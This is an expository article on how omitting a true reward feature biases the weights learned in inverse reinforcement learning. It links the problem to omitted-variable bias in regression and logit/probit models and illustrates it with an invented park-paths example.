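# Proxy weights in inverse reinforcement learning when a true reward feature is omitted

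## Learning a reward when one of its features is missing

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the goal of a person or other agent from its behavior. Most of these methods describe the goal as a list of measurable properties, called features, each with a numerical weight. People usually choose the features beforehand, and the method computes the weights. When the agent cares about a property missing from the list, listed features that tend to occur with it receive weight in its place, much as in a regression that omits a relevant variable. This misplaced weight may do little harm while the properties occur together, but a great deal once they no longer do.

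### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of successive decisions. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in each state, and a discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is one complete sequence of states and actions. The value of the policy is the total discounted reward that it collects on average.

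Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for a high-value policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind observed optimal behaviour. The person or agent who is observed is called the demonstrator, and the algorithm that infers the reward is called the learner. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives examples of the data, such as workers' choices between job offers, customers' coupon redemptions, physicians' treatment decisions and expert pilots' helicopter flights. Each dataset contains states, actions and next states, but no rewards. Kang also proves that, under a suitable normalisation, one widespread form of inverse reinforcement learning is the same probabilistic model as the dynamic discrete choice models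 that economists had developed using different terminology.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward. One is imitation, where it hardly matters whether the reward matches the demonstrator's real aims as long as it helps a machine behave well. The other is understanding what the demonstrator prefers, which requires the reward itself to be right. A missing feature puts the second purpose at risk immediately, and the first when the machine moves to a new setting, which is where inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to have its advantage. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a copied policy useless while leaving the reward function valid. This argument holds only if the reward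 function is based on what the demonstrator cared about.

### Why designers choose the features

Driving is the standard illustration. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and from the curb, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently and still do not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Naming the considerations is easy enough; the trouble lies in saying how much each one counts. So they assume that the features are known, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

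$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

Here $\phi_1(s)$ to $\phi_k(s)$ are the values of the features in state $s$, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_k$ must be inferred from the demonstrations. A policy's feature expectation is the average total of a feature over the trajectories that the policy produces. The policy's value is the same weighted sum with feature expectations in place of feature values, so two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, so it need not recover the true weights.

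A finite set of features also reduces the number of demonstrations needed, because it shrinks the space of possible reward functions, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. Arora and Doshi describe the best-known early success, in which a computer learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features and used the resulting reward to fly advanced manoeuvres. The main alternative is to train a neural network to construct its own features from the raw state. Bobu and colleagues object that such a network needs a large and varied set of demonstrations. In their example, a person moves a cup around a laptop to avoid spilling liquid on it. A robot that sees only this movement could equally well infer that she likes to keep the cup upright or that she likes curved trajectories.

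A short list of features has to include the right ones, and Bobu and colleagues hold that for most real tasks nobody, not even an expert designer, can specify in advance every feature that might matter. They describe any finite list as a truncation of an infinite collection of functions. They add that combining the features more flexibly does not help, because a neural network that receives only the listed features has no more access to the missing one than a weighted sum does. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also start from the observation that good features are not known in general, and they select features from a pool of polynomial functions of the state. Weighted sums are still used, however. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adopts one for a robot that learns from human input, with features that designers write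 by hand, that an algorithm learns, or that a large language model proposes from a description of the task. A language model's list can also have gaps.

### A park with 100 paths

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) describes the problem of missing reward features using the example of a car that learns from a human driver. The driver attends to high-level properties of a traffic scene, while the car has distance sensors and cameras. The true reward is linear in the driver's features, and the car fits a linear reward in its own features, which in the simplest case are a subset of the driver's.

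An observed feature is a measured property that the learner's reward may use. An omitted feature is a property that the true reward depends on but the learner's reward cannot use. The true reward is $w\cdot\phi(s) + v\,u(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the vector of observed features, $u(s)$ is the omitted feature, and $w$ and $v$ are their true weights. The learner's reward is $\hat{w}\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\hat{w}$ contains the weights it estimates. The proxy weight is the part of an observed feature's learned weight that stands in for the omitted feature.

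A small invented example shows all of these at once. A robot learns from a person who repeatedly crosses a park, each time by one of 100 paths. The paths are equally available, so a person with no preference among them would take each one equally often. This person prefers firm ground, so the true reward for a crossing is 2 if the path is firm ($u = 1$) and 0 if it is soft ($u = 0$). The robot has no feature for firmness, only one for colour, with $g = 1$ if the path looks grey and $g = 0$ otherwise. In the park where the person gives the demonstrations, called the demonstration environment, most firm paths happen to be grey.

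| | Firm ($u = 1$) | Soft ($u = 0$) | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey ($g = 1$) | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not grey ($g = 0$) | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Suppose the person favours firm paths but does not always take one. Most crossings will then be on grey paths, because 45 of the 50 firm paths are grey. The robot can explain this pattern only through its weight on colour, so it will give grey a clearly positive weight. That weight will be somewhat below 2, because the person seldom takes the five soft grey paths and often takes the five firm paths that are not grey. How far below 2 it falls depends on the rule the person uses to choose.

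Colour has no weight in the true reward, so any weight the robot gives to grey is proxy weight. In this park the error is tolerable, because a robot that acted on it would keep to grey paths and be on firm ground nine times in ten. But if the grey paths were mud in another deployment environment (the setting where the robot later uses the learned reward), the same robot could do very badly there.

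### Two neighbouring problems

An inferred reward can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the choice of features, and the literature on these is larger. The oldest difficulty is that several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. As Arora and Doshi recount, Ng and Russell noticed that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. A less trivial source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. After discounting, the term added on entering a state cancels the term subtracted on leaving it. The change to a trajectory's total reward therefore depends only on where the trajectory began, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement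 Learning* (2026) gives a general version of this result for demonstrators whose choices are partly random in a specified way. If the starting distribution and the transition rule are fixed, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes in places that the demonstrator has no chance of reaching.

When a feature is omitted, the true reward is not among the candidates, whereas ambiguity only prevents the learner from singling it out. The park example has almost no ambiguity. Each crossing is a single choice, and only adding the same constant to every path's reward would leave the person's behaviour unchanged. Once the learner has fixed a rule for how people choose, the crossings therefore determine a unique weight on grey. Observing more crossings only makes the robot more certain of that weight, even though it misdescribes the person.

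The separation is less clean in other cases, because omitting a feature can itself create ambiguity. Haug and colleagues construct a row of five cells with rewards that rise from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right, and a learner whose only feature marks the middle cell. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, while its mirror image goes left and alternates between the first two. Neither stays in the middle cell, so the two policies have identical feature expectations for this learner. Even with perfect demonstrations of the best policy, the learner cannot tell it from one that collects negative reward. The feature carries no information about which end is better, so its weight cannot act as a proxy for the missing reward feature.

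The second neighbouring problem is a wrong model of how people choose. Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are linked, and Skalse and Abate name three assumptions that most algorithms rely on. Under optimality, the demonstrator always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. Under maximal causal entropy, the demonstrator collects reward while keeping its choices as random as it can. Human beings fit none of these exactly. Skalse and Abate call a model misspecified when the learner assumes a different function from rewards to behaviour than the one that generated the data, and they ask which differences still let the learner infer a reward equivalent to the true one. A later analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*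 (2024), concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They do show that, when actions are continuous, they can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose data lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This construction is contrived, however, since it changes the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the actions that appear in the data. They then assume that action probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, an action that has become less likely as a parameter increases may not become more likely again as the parameter increases further. Under that assumption, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times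 the average divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour, so a better model of people lowers the bound on the error. Their experiments in grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, some with real human demonstrations, were consistent with this.

Neither group's theory covers a missing feature. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function that the states and actions can express, and Hong and colleagues assume that the true parameters exist and that the data identify them uniquely. Even if the robot in the park had a perfectly accurate model of how the person chooses, it would still put weight on grey. Hong and colleagues recommend improving the model of human choice, but that would not correct this error.

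### A missing feature or a missing record

A feature can be missing in two ways, which differ in whether the data could ever reveal the omission. In the first, the learner can tell the states apart but has no feature that expresses what matters about them. In the cup and laptop example, the robot's record of positions is enough to compute the distance between the two objects, but the robot has no function that computes it. In the park example, the learner would have a record of which of the 100 paths the person took on each crossing. A reward that depends only on colour predicts that all 50 paths of one colour are equally popular. The record would contradict this, because the person would keep returning to the same five non-grey paths. Someone could then examine those five paths, find what they have in common, and add it as a feature.

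In the second form, the variable is missing from the recorded data. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the analyst's dataset does not include it. Conventional inverse reinforcement learning would probably conclude that B has the higher reward and that 25% of the doctors act suboptimally. An equally good explanation is that every doctor chose well using information that was not recorded. The choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the record or the doctors more, and Benac and colleagues trust the doctors more. In an earlier post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning,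 Steinhardt and Evans made the general point that an agent with more information than the analyst supposes can look irrational while acting optimally.

Benac and colleagues distinguish this from partial observability in Markov decision processes, where the decision-maker also cannot see part of the state, whereas their doctors saw everything they needed.

This second form can also occur in the park. Suppose the record of each crossing is one word, "grey" or "other". The robot would learn exactly the same weight on grey as before, because colour is its only feature. But the contradiction would be gone. One weight is enough to reproduce the share of crossings on grey paths exactly, so no number of recorded crossings would reveal that a feature is missing. Only someone who knew the park or asked the person could find out. Econometricians have worked for decades with data that omit relevant variables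 in this way, and Benac and colleagues present their method as a counterpart, for sequences of decisions, to the analysis of omitted-variable bias in regression.

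## Omitted-variable bias in regression and choice models, 1950s to 1980s

A regression relates an outcome to other variables by giving each of them a weight. Least squares, the standard method, picks the weights that minimise the average squared prediction error. The effect of a missing variable is easier to follow in a regression than in reward learning, because the regression data include the outcome, while a reward learner has only choices. Suppose someone had written down the true reward of each of the 100 paths in the park, and an analyst tried to explain these rewards by colour alone.

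### The size of the bias

Let $y$ be the outcome, $g$ an observed variable and $u$ an omitted one, with true weights $w$ and $v$:

$$y = a + w g + v u + \varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ collects all other influences, which average zero and do not correlate with $g$ or $u$. Econometricians call this the long regression. The analyst has no data on $u$ and fits the short regression, of $y$ on $g$ alone. To find the slope that results, regress the omitted variable on the observed one:

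$$u = \delta_0 + \delta g + r, \qquad \delta = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(u,g)}{\operatorname{var}(g)}$$

The slope $\delta$ is the projection coefficient. It is the average difference in $u$ that goes with a difference of one unit in $g$, whatever the reason for the association. The remainder $r$ is the part of $u$ that a straight line in $g$ does not capture, and least squares always leaves a remainder that has no correlation with $g$. Substituting this expression for $u$ into the long regression gives

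$$y = (a + v\delta_0) + (w + v\delta)\,g + (v r + \varepsilon)$$

Neither $r$ nor $\varepsilon$ correlates with $g$, so the last bracket does not either. The least-squares line is the only straight line in $g$ whose error averages zero and is uncorrelated with $g$, so the short regression has the slope $w + v\delta$. As data accumulate, the analyst's estimate converges to this slope rather than to $w$. The difference, $v\delta$, is the proxy weight.

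In the park, half the paths are grey, half are firm, and 45 per cent are both. The covariance of colour and firmness is $0.45 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.20$ and the variance of colour is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so their ratio is $\delta = 0.8$. With $v = 2$ and $w = 0$, the slope on grey is 1.6. The fitted line predicts a reward of 1.8 for a grey path and 0.2 for any other, the true average for each group. It explains 64 per cent of the variance in reward.

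*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, proves the same result for any number of variables on either side. The proof assumes no probability model, so in any dataset the short regression's weights equal the long regression's weights plus the product of the two fitted quantities that correspond to $\delta$ and $v$. The textbook compares this to the chain rule in calculus. If $u$ were an exact function of $g$, changing $g$ would change $y$ directly, at the rate $w$, and also through $u$, at the rate $v\delta$. But a regression does not establish that changing $g$ changes $u$, and in the park, making a path grey does not make it firm.

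### Where the formula came from

This result predates its more familiar name. Statisticians call it Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper by William Cochran, who credited Ronald Fisher's 1925 work. Econometricians call the same equation the omitted variable bias formula, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

The concept of omitted-variable bias entered economics in the 1950s, largely through Henri Theil. Nerlove, in the memoir *Zvi Griliches*, recounts that Theil visited the University of Chicago in 1954–55 and that his lectures provided the framework for a 1957 paper by Griliches, then a graduate student there, on bias in estimates of production functions. Theil published *Specification errors and the estimation of economic relationships* the same year. *Omitted Variable Bias and Cross Section Regression* credits him with developing and popularising the formula for the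 bias. Leser, in *Structural parameter estimation with omitted variables*, lists Wold and Faxér among the others who wrote on the subject in 1957. He also cites Geary's observation that the variables an analyst includes in a real regression are unlikely to be uncorrelated with the relevant ones left out, which would make some bias normal.

### Its direction, and how it spreads

With one observed variable, the estimated weight is too high if $v$ and $\delta$ have the same sign and too low if they have opposite signs. When the bias is opposite in sign to the true weight and larger in magnitude, the estimate has the wrong sign. If the person in the park mildly disliked grey, with $w = -0.5$, the analyst would still find a slope of $-0.5 + 1.6 = 1.1$ and conclude that grey was attractive.

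The best-known application concerns schooling and pay. Abler people may earn more and also stay in school longer, so the schooling coefficient in a regression that omits ability may include some of the effect of ability. Griliches (1977), in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, reports regressions for 1,362 young American men that hold age constant. An extra year of schooling went with a wage about 2.2 per cent higher when he left out IQ scores, and 1.4 per cent higher when he included them. Dividing the 0.8-point difference by the IQ weight of 0.23 per cent per point gives a projection coefficient of roughly 3.5 IQ points per year of schooling.

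Griliches distrusted such figures as general estimates of the bias. When he held work experience constant instead of age, the absolute bias was similar but the weight on schooling was about three times as large, so the relative bias fell by a factor of four. More fundamentally, the projection coefficient depends on the sample. Colleges had changed their selection rules over time, and ability may be related to schooling differently among brothers than among strangers. Griliches also doubted that the bias was upward. When he treated schooling, too, as measured with error and allowed it to correlate with the unexplained part of earnings, the evidence for an upward bias disappeared and possibly reversed.

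With several observed variables, each has its own projection coefficient, which comes from regressing $u$ on all of them together:

$$\hat{w}_j = w_j + v\,\delta_j$$

Each $\delta_j$ measures how $u$ varies with one observed variable when the others stay fixed. It can differ in sign from the simple correlation between that variable and $u$. Suppose that the analyst also records which paths have lamps and that firm paths are distributed as follows.

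| | With lamps | Without lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 35 of 40 firm | 10 of 10 firm |
| Not grey | 0 of 10 firm | 5 of 40 firm |

Of the 50 lit paths, 35 are firm, compared with 15 of the 50 unlit ones, so a regression of reward on lamps alone would give lamps a weight of 0.8. Among paths of the same colour, however, lit paths are firm less often than unlit ones, by 12.5 percentage points for both colours. A regression on colour and lamps together therefore gives 1.75 to grey and −0.25 to lamps. *Linear Model and Extensions* treats this kind of sign change, which occurs when another variable enters the regression, as a form of Simpson's paradox. The true weight on lamps is zero, so both estimates for lamps are entirely proxy weight. For the same reason, a variable that is uncorrelated with $u$ can acquire proxy weight if it correlates with an observed variable that is correlated with $u$.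 Checking each observed variable separately against a suspected omission is therefore not enough to rule out proxy weight.

### Predicting a reward and changing a path

The biased slope of 1.6 is the correct one to use for predicting outcomes on new paths from the same population. *Linear regression*, a textbook chapter, defines the best linear predictor as the linear function of a variable that best predicts the outcome, without any claim about causes. In the park, the colour-only line is that predictor, and its average squared error is 0.36. Giving colour its true weight of zero, and so predicting the overall average of 1 for every path, would raise the average squared error to 1.

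The same slope gives the wrong prediction if someone paints a soft brown path grey. The line predicts that the reward will rise from 0.2 to 1.8, but the true reward remains 0 because the ground is still soft. If someone painted every path grey, the predicted average would be 1.8 and the true average would still be 1. The slope describes how reward differs between paths of different colours in a park where colour and firmness usually go together, not the effect of changing colour alone.

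Griliches had drawn this distinction for his own early work, which used the relation between schooling and earnings to measure schooling's contribution to economic growth. He argued that omitted variables would do no harm there if they were uncorrelated with schooling or if their relationship with schooling persisted into the forecast period. In the notation used here, these conditions are that $\delta$ is zero or that it stays the same. He thought the danger was much greater in studies that attribute the unexplained part of earnings to a specific cause, such as discrimination, because these depend on the regression having accounted for everything else.

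Spanos, in an article on the omitted-variables argument, treats omitted variables as a problem of substantive rather than statistical adequacy. He calls a model statistically adequate if its probability assumptions are valid for the data, and substantively adequate if it also includes the relevant variables and has the right causal structure. The park example supports his view, since the colour-only line passes exactly through both group averages, just as the robot's single weight reproduced the one-word record of crossings.

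### Choices instead of measured outcomes

Kang's equivalence proof showed that discrete choice models are closer to reward learning than ordinary regression is. In the simplest version, a person accepts an option if its hidden value, $w g + v u + \varepsilon$ plus a constant, is positive, and refuses it otherwise. The term $\varepsilon$ now represents random variation in the person's decisions. The model is a probit if this variation is normally distributed and a logit if it follows a logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails.

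*Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models* extended Theil's method of regressing omitted variables on included ones to quantal choice models. It found that including superfluous variables does not prevent the other weights from converging to their correct values, but omitting a variable can change the weights in two ways. First, the omitted variable may be correlated with included ones, as in ordinary regression. Second, the random term changes because it absorbs whatever the model omits, even when the omitted variable is uncorrelated with every included variable.

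The reason lies in the scale. Multiplying the hidden value by any positive number leaves its sign, and so every decision, unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether a person has strong preferences and erratic judgement or weak preferences and steady judgement. Analysts settle the matter by convention, fixing the variance of the random term at 1 in a probit and at about 3.29 in a logit. A weight then measures the importance of a variable relative to the randomness. If the analyst omits $u$, and $u$ is uncorrelated with $g$, the term $v u$ becomes part of the randomness, and in a probit the variance rises from 1 to $1 + v^2\operatorname{var}(u)$. Restoring the conventional variance of 1 means dividing everything by its square root:

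$$\hat{w} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{1 + v^2\operatorname{var}(u)}}$$

If the omitted term adds a variance of 1, equal to the random term's own variance, a true weight of 1 is estimated as 0.71. If it adds a variance of 3, the estimate is 0.5. The formula is exact when $u$ is normally distributed.

Yatchew and Griliches published this argument in 1985. In *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (2005), Cramer calls theirs the first straightforward derivation and describes the earlier literature as a few isolated articles. In several of those articles, researchers looked for conditions under which an omission would do no harm, but found none that was generally useful. In medicine, Gail and co-authors raised a related problem in 1984 for randomised experiments, where the treatment is independent of everything the analyst leaves out and the omission would not bias the treatment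 effect estimated by an ordinary linear regression.

Lee (1980), in *Specification Error in Multinomial Logit Models*, a discussion paper that appeared in a journal in 1982, proved that an omitted variable $u$ causes no bias in a logit if it is independent of the included variable $g$ among people who gave the same response. By Bayes' rule, the odds of acceptance are then a product of one factor that involves only $g$ and another that involves only $u$, so dropping $u$ leaves the factor for $g$ unchanged. Independence in the population as a whole is not enough. If $g$ and $u$ are independent in the population and both make acceptance more likely, someone who accepted an option that scored low on $g$ probably did so because it scored high on $u$. The two variables are therefore negatively related within each response, and the weight on $g$ shrinks towards zero.

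Cramer (2006) measured the effect in simulations in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*. He drew samples of 3,000 choices from a logit with two independent variables, each with a true weight of 1 and each contributing as much variance as the random term. The scaling formula predicts that omitting one variable multiplies the weight on the other by about 0.7. Over 100 samples, the average weight on the remaining variable fell from 1.000 to 0.664. Cramer attributes the extra shrinkage to the shape of the new random term, which is the sum of a normal and a logistic variable and so is no longer logistic, as the logit assumes. When the omitted variable took only two values, each half the time, the average fell to 0.606.

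This shrinkage divides all the remaining weights by the same number, so their ratios do not change. The average effect of a variable on the probability of acceptance also stays almost the same, because smaller weights move the predicted probabilities towards one half, where a given change in value has the largest effect on them. In Cramer's main simulation, the average effect is 0.129 with and without the missing variable. Wooldridge had already proved the result about average effects for probits with a normally distributed omitted variable. But analysts cannot compare weights between datasets in which the omitted variables vary by different amounts.

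When the omitted variable also correlates with $g$, both changes occur together. Only the remainder $r$ joins the randomness, while the predictable part of $u$ loads onto $g$, so for a normal $r$ that is independent of $g$ the probit weight becomes

$$\hat{w} = \frac{w + v\delta}{\sqrt{1 + v^2\operatorname{var}(r)}}$$

In the park example, suppose the person considers one path at a time and accepts it when $-1 + 2u + \varepsilon$ is positive, with $\varepsilon$ normal and of variance 1. They accept 84 per cent of the firm paths and 16 per cent of the soft ones, and therefore 77 per cent of the grey paths and 23 per cent of the others. The colour-only probit that reproduces these last two shares gives grey a weight of 1.50. The formula gives 1.37, and the two differ because firmness takes only two values, so its remainder is far from normal. Both weights are below the 1.6 of the linear regression.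 The average effect is also wrong here. The model predicts that painting a brown path grey would raise the chance of acceptance from 23 to 77 per cent, but painting the path would not change that chance.

### Representations that lose a variable

Modern datasets often contain the relevant variable in some form, but analysts compress the data before using them and can lose the variable. *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an economist estimating how demand for a cardigan in an online shop responds to price. Different colours of the cardigan sell at different prices and probably differ in popularity, and the colour is visible mainly in the photograph. The economist uses a neural network to convert the photograph and description into a list of numbers, and controls for those numbers. If the conversion loses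 information about colour, the estimated effect of price includes part of the effect of colour.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues adapt a general formula for the bias that also covers nonlinear relationships. The compression introduces two errors, one in predicting the outcome and one in the weights that make cases with different treatments (here, prices) comparable. The bias is the average product of these errors, which reduces to the product of $v$ and $\delta$ in the linear case. It is zero if the compression preserves everything that matters for either predicting the outcome or computing the weights, whatever else it discards. This is hard to check from the compressed data, because the check would require learning both relationships from the original photographs and text. *Long Story Short* (2021) expresses the general formula in shares of explained variance, so an analyst can assess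 how strong an omitted variable would have to be to matter.

Training the network to predict the outcome well doesn't remove the problem. In *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024) studied the wage gap between men and women with the same career history, using a model that had learned compact representations of careers from 24 million résumés. They show that further training to predict wages can still leave an arbitrarily large bias unless the model recovers the exact relationship between careers and wages, because such training may discard details that add little to the wage prediction but differ between men and women. They instead trained the representation to reduce the bias directly. A reward learner that builds its own features from raw states can have the same bias if it is trained only to predict behaviour.

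*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes how the remaining components of a representation stand in for a missing feature when a model scores applicants. Suppose that public service is relevant to the score and that women do more of it, but the representation fails to capture it. The components that the representation does capture, and that differ between men and women, then act as proxies for public service. Changing only the signs of gender in an application would change its score, even if the past scores used to train the model were free of bias.

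## Matching the demonstrator's observed features, 2000 to 2004

The first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning differed from the economists' models, which estimate weights from the frequency of choices. Ng and Russell searched for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng's method matched feature expectations and had a performance guarantee, but one step in the proof of that guarantee depends on a complete list of features.

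### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents three algorithms. One needs the demonstrator's complete policy and gives each of a finite number of states its own reward. Another also needs the complete policy but covers infinitely many states by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features. The third and most realistic also uses a weighted sum but works from a finite set of observed trajectories, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

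Many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, so Ng and Russell added a preference among them. Arora and Doshi describe the result as a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. The constraints require the demonstrated policy to be optimal. The objective favours small rewards and a large gap between the values of the best and next-best actions, summed over all states.

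A table that gives each state its own reward cannot omit a feature as long as the learner can tell the states apart. Suppose a person in the park uses all 50 firm paths and never takes a soft one. A table that gives every firm path the same high reward and every soft path a lower one makes this behaviour optimal. A reward based only on colour cannot explain why the person avoids soft paths. A positive weight on grey would make the five firm paths that are not grey worse choices, and a negative weight would make the 45 grey ones worse. Only a weight of zero is consistent with the person using all 50, and it makes every path equally good, including the soft ones.

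### Learning a policy instead of a reward

Abbeel and Ng dropped the requirement that the demonstrator behave optimally. Their algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. In each round it looks for the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, and then computes an optimal policy for those weights. It stops when no weights of limited size give the demonstrator an advantage larger than a chosen tolerance. The designer can then inspect the policies and pick one, or let the algorithm mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory and following it to the end. The algorithm chooses the probabilities that bring the average feature totals as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

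In the park example, suppose the person takes each path with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. A firm path is then $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as a soft one, and the person takes firm paths 88.1 per cent of the time and grey ones 80.5 per cent of the time. The robot, which has only the colour feature, might start with a policy that takes all 100 paths equally often, so it is on grey paths half the time. The person takes grey paths more often than that, so the algorithm puts a positive weight on grey and computes an optimal policy, which always takes a grey path. The person's share of grey paths lies between the two policies' shares of 50 and 100 per cent, so no weight on grey gives the person a higher reward than both policies, and the algorithm stops. Following the random policy on 39 per cent of crossings and the always-grey policy on 61 per cent matches the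 person's share of grey paths.

### The guarantee, line by line

Abbeel and Ng assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. Let $\pi_D$ be the demonstrator's policy, $\pi_L$ the learner's, and $\mu(\pi)$ the vector of a policy's feature expectations. Suppose that $\mu(\pi_L)$ is within a distance $\tau$ of $\mu(\pi_D)$. The guarantee concerns the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward $R$:

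$$\text{gap} = \Big|\,E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi_D\Big] - E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi_L\Big]\Big|$$

The next line replaces $R(s_t)$ with $w\cdot\phi(s_t)$. The weights are the same in every state, so they can be moved outside the sum and the average:

$$\text{gap} = |\,w\cdot\mu(\pi_D) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_L)\,|$$

This replacement is where the proof needs the true reward to be a weighted sum of the observed features, and it needs this in every state that either policy reaches. The next line holds for any two vectors, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

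$$\text{gap} \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi_D) - \mu(\pi_L)\|$$

The absolute values of the entries of $w$ add up to at most 1, so the length of $w$ is at most 1. Since the distance between the feature expectations is at most $\tau$, the gap is also at most $\tau$.

The proof does not use the learned weights, so the guarantee holds even when they contain large errors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents it as a guarantee of performance comparable to the expert's even when the recovered reward differs from the true one. The guarantee does not cover a recovered reward that lacks a feature of the true one. Syed and Schapire, building on this work in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, stated the condition more explicitly by describing the true reward as a combination of "known and observable features".

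The guarantee also depends on the limit on the length of $w$. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that it holds only if the learner's features have the same scale as those in the true reward. If the learner records a feature at a hundredth of its true scale, a mismatch of $\tau$ in the learner's units is a mismatch of $100\tau$ in the true reward's units. An omitted feature is the limiting case, with a scale of zero, where the learner detects no mismatch however large it is.

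Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many demonstrations are enough. With $k$ features, the gap is at most $\tau$ with probability at least $1-p$ if the number of trajectories is at least

$$\frac{2k}{(\tau(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{p}$$

The number of trajectories required by this formula depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. Removing half the features therefore more than halves the required number of trajectories, whether or not the demonstrator cared about the removed features.

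### Rewards that are only roughly a weighted sum

Abbeel and Ng considered rewards that their features cannot express exactly. If the true reward is $w\cdot\phi(s) + e(s)$, where $e(s)$ is a residual, they state that performance degrades gracefully, meaning that the learner's policy is worse than the demonstrator's by at most an amount proportional to the largest absolute value of $e$ in any state.

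If the residual never exceeds $m$ in size, its discounted total over a trajectory never exceeds $m/(1-\gamma)$. The totals for two policies can therefore differ by at most $2m/(1-\gamma)$, which is added to the $\tau$ from the original guarantee. Abbeel and Ng used a discount factor of 0.99 in their main experiment, which makes the added term $200m$. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, the values of any two policies differ by at most 200. A residual of at most 0.05 therefore limits the extra loss to 10, or 5 per cent of that maximum.

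This limit on the loss is reassuring when the residual is small everywhere, as when the learner fits a straight line to a slightly curved true reward. It is much less reassuring when a whole feature is missing, because it depends on the worst state, however rare that state is. In the park, any reward based on colour must give a firm grey path and a soft grey path the same value, although their true rewards differ by 2, so it must be wrong by at least 1 for one of them. The limit for a single crossing is then 2, the whole difference between always walking on firm ground and never doing so. It would still be 2 if 49 of the 50 grey paths were firm, because the calculation does not use the correlation between colour and firmness.

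Researchers at the time responded by enlarging the feature set. Abbeel and Ng noted that one feature for every combination of state and action could express any reward, and they called for automatic ways to construct and select features. Bobu and colleagues cite two later methods of this kind. Ratliff and co-authors (2007) trained regression trees on a base set of features, and Levine and co-authors (2010) combined simple features into logical conjunctions.

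### The loss that remains after a perfect match

Now let the true reward be $w\cdot\phi(s) + v\,u(s)$, and let the learner match the observed features exactly, so that $\mu(\pi_L) = \mu(\pi_D)$. The terms in $w$ cancel. If $U(\pi)$ is the feature expectation of the omitted feature, the learner's loss relative to the demonstrator is

$$v\,\big(U(\pi_D) - U(\pi_L)\big)$$

More demonstrations or a smaller tolerance cannot reduce this loss, because neither affects $U(\pi_L)$. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* later bounded the loss for learners with fewer features than their teachers.

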